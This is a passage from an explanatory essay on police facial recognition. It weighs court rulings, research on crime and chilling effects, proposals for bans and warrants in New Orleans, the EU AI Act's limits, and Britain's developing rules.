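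Glukhin believed that police had used face recognition twice, first on the pictures and then on live video from the metro. The Russian government neither confirmed nor denied it. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights accepted his account, partly because nothing else explained how police had found him so fast. It ruled unanimously that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression.

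In *Project Dystopia*, an article for the campaign group Electronic Privacy Information Center, Agaro (2025) takes the ruling to mean that live mass face recognition is incompatible with a democratic society. The court's finding was narrower, as it concerned a peaceful protester who had posed no danger, and the judges accepted that using the technology against serious crime could be legitimate.

Surveillance may also change people's behaviour even when no one is arrested. In a 2019 survey for the London Policing Ethics Panel, 38 percent of 16-to-24-year-olds said they would stay away from events where police used live face recognition, though they may go anyway. Jonathon Penney (2016) measured actual behaviour, but online. He found that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, which were legal to read, fell immediately after the 2013 revelations about American internet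 surveillance and kept falling.

The best evidence on face recognition itself comes from China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja and colleagues compared local governments' purchases of AI for public security, much of it face recognition, with records of unrest. Governments bought more after protests, and weather that favoured protest then produced less unrest in places that had bought more. Using the weather helps isolate the effect of the purchases because governments don't control it. But places that bought cameras may have tightened control in other ways too, and Chinese police can punish protesters far more freely than police in most countries, so the size of the effect would not carry over to London or New Orleans.

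### The case for use and the evidence on crime

Police and other supporters say the technology finds dangerous and missing people sooner, and finds some whom officers would otherwise overlook. Lagarde says it lets his staff handle more "needle-in-a-haystack requests" and miss less. Kirkpatrick credits it with identifying one of the ten escaped prisoners on the day they broke out. Tim Blake, whose French Quarter bar hosts one of the cameras, says his staff feel safer and people behave better when someone is watching.

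The Federation of American Scientists adds that the FBI and a child protection charity identified or arrested 68 trafficking suspects in 2023, and that the charity uses software with face recognition to find trafficked children. It also mentions almost 3,000 missing children identified in Delhi, but that figure deserves caution because Delhi's police told a court in 2018 that the system's accuracy was 2 percent. Individual successes can matter enormously to a family, but they do not show how many of these people police would have found without face recognition, or how often searches failed.

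Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues (2024) tried to measure the effect of police face recognition on crime in *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities*. Using data from 268 cities from 1997 to 2020, they compared changes in violent crime after a police force adopted face recognition with changes over the same years in cities that had not. Comparing changes removes the effects of steady differences between cities, such as in poverty, and of national trends that affect them all. Adoption was associated with lower rates of serious violence and homicide, and cities that adopted earlier had larger falls in homicide. The researchers found no sign that adoption increased racial disparities in arrests for violent offences.

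This is better evidence than a police force's list of arrests, but it can't prove that face recognition caused the fall. A city that buys the software may also hire detectives or replace its records system, and the software's estimated effect would then include the effects of those changes. Police forces have also concealed their use of face recognition, as in New Orleans, so adoption dates are uncertain. Some of the same researchers reported in 2022 that forces with face recognition had wider gaps between Black and white arrest rates, which is hard to reconcile with the later finding.

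The study also provides little evidence about linked cameras. American police before 2020 mostly searched with a picture after a crime, so any benefit came from those searches. Eric Piza and colleagues (2019) reviewed forty years of research on video surveillance and found about 13 percent less crime in areas with cameras than in comparable areas without them. The effect was strongest in car parks, and they found no significant effect on violent crime. Neither study shows whether live recognition across a network adds anything to ordinary video and later searches.

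### Bans, warrants and audits

Supporters of a ban argue that a network built to find murderers will not stay limited to them. Agaro points out that New Orleans police broke even the modest limits set in 2022, and concludes that the council should restore the ban instead of granting more authority. The police had also used face recognition before the 2020 ban while denying it, so a ban would need enforcement too. But compliance with a ban is easier to check because any search is a violation, while a rule allowing searches for violent crime requires somebody to examine the reason for each one.

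A ban can also hinder the search for an abducted child, so many American laws stop short of one. Agaro names six states that forbid indiscriminate live recognition: Maryland, Montana, Virginia, Utah, Maine and Vermont. Biometric Update's *New Orleans debates real-time facial recognition legislation* names California, Massachusetts and Virginia. Only Virginia is on both lists, which suggests that such lists depend heavily on what counts as a prohibition.

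A middle position between a ban and unrestricted use would permit searches under controls. Biometric Update's *New Orleans to vote on nation’s first real-time facial recognition policing program* reports calls for audit logs, minimum match scores, a way to appeal, and restrictions at protests and sensitive places. Narrow watchlists are another possible control. A list of 50 people wanted for violent crimes produces fewer false alarms than a list of 17,000, and is short enough for a judge or auditor to read in full.

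One safeguard is to require police to get a warrant before searching past sightings. The US Supreme Court held in *United States v. Jones* (2012) that attaching a GPS tracker to a car is a search, and in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) that police generally need a warrant for a week or more of someone's phone location records. The closest case to linked cameras is from Baltimore, where aircraft photographed most of the city every second during daylight. Although people appeared only as dots, a federal appeal court found in 2021 that the programme required a warrant, because police could follow a dot home and combine it with other records to identify the person, much as they could with a camera log that contains no names.

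The Baltimore reasoning applies to police. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, worries that surveillance by private people "will circumvent those protections", and calls the arrangement in New Orleans a "shell game". Lagarde asks police for a case number before each face search, but he uses his own hot lists without one. A case number confirms that an investigation exists, but no judge has considered whether the search is justified. Public-records laws do not cover his organisation, so outsiders can't audit it unless he lets them. Controls on police searches would not close this gap unless they also covered information that private networks volunteer to police.

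### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act takes the middle position on live recognition and bans scraping. Both rules have applied since 2 February 2025. Fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover have been possible since that August.

Article 5 forbids police to use real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places, with three exceptions:

- a targeted search for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
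- a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- locating or identifying a suspect in one of a list of serious crimes, such as murder, rape or armed robbery, that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

An exception applies only in a country that has passed its own law to allow it. Police must then look for specific people, limit the time and area, and assess the effect on fundamental rights. A court or an independent authority must approve each use in advance. In an urgent case, police may start first but must apply for approval within 24 hours. If the request is rejected, they must stop and delete the results.

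Routinely scanning faces on a shopping street against a watchlist of 17,000 people, covering many kinds of offence, would be hard to fit within these limits.

The rule covers only "real-time" identification. Searching a recording later falls under the looser rules for "high-risk" systems, which forbid untargeted searches and require approval within 48 hours, except for a first attempt to identify a suspect. These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest. In March 2025 Hungary's parliament let police use face recognition for any petty offence, including attending a banned Pride march. Critics called this a breach of the Act. A government can reply that its police compare still pictures afterwards, which is not "real-time". But marchers who expect a fine by post have much the same reason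 to stay at home as those who expect to be stopped on the spot.

The EU AI Act's ban on live face recognition covers police and those who act on their behalf, so private use falls mostly under the GDPR. If an organisation like Project NOLA sent police an unsolicited tip, it would be unclear whether it was acting on their behalf.

The scraping rule bans, without exception, AI systems that create or expand face recognition databases through "untargeted scraping" of images from the internet or CCTV footage. That closely describes Clearview's method, but the rule applies to whoever builds the database. Data protection law matters more for police officers who only search one. Sweden's data protection authority fined the national police 2.5 million kronor in 2021 after officers had used Clearview without permission.

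### Police rules in Britain

Britain has no statute specifically for police face recognition. Police rely on their general powers and on data protection, equality and human rights law. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police in a case brought by Ed Bridges, whose face the force had probably scanned at a protest and on a shopping street. The judges objected that the force's policies left officers too much freedom to decide who went on a watchlist and where the cameras went, but they did not reject live recognition as such.

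National guidance followed, and forces wrote more detailed policies. The High Court upheld the Metropolitan Police's policy in 2026. These rules are still only policies, so a force can rewrite them without Parliament's approval.

In December 2025 the Home Office opened a consultation on a dedicated legal framework for police use of face recognition. It proposed that the seriousness of the offence and the degree of intrusion should decide when police may use the technology and who has to authorise it. The framework would cover both live and later searches, and might extend to related technologies such as software that infers emotions. A single new body would take on the oversight that several regulators now share. Ministers also asked when police should be able to search government collections such as passport photographs.

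Which gallery police may search matters most for linking, since a passport gallery contains people they have never arrested. Big Brother Watch found that police searches of the passport database by face rose from 2 in 2020 to 417 in 2023, without a specific law or much public notice. Police search custody photographs far more often, 25,000 times a month, but the passport database would let them identify most British adults.

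In January 2026, without waiting for the new law, the government announced that the number of vans with live face recognition would rise from 10 to 50, enough to make them available to every police force in England and Wales.
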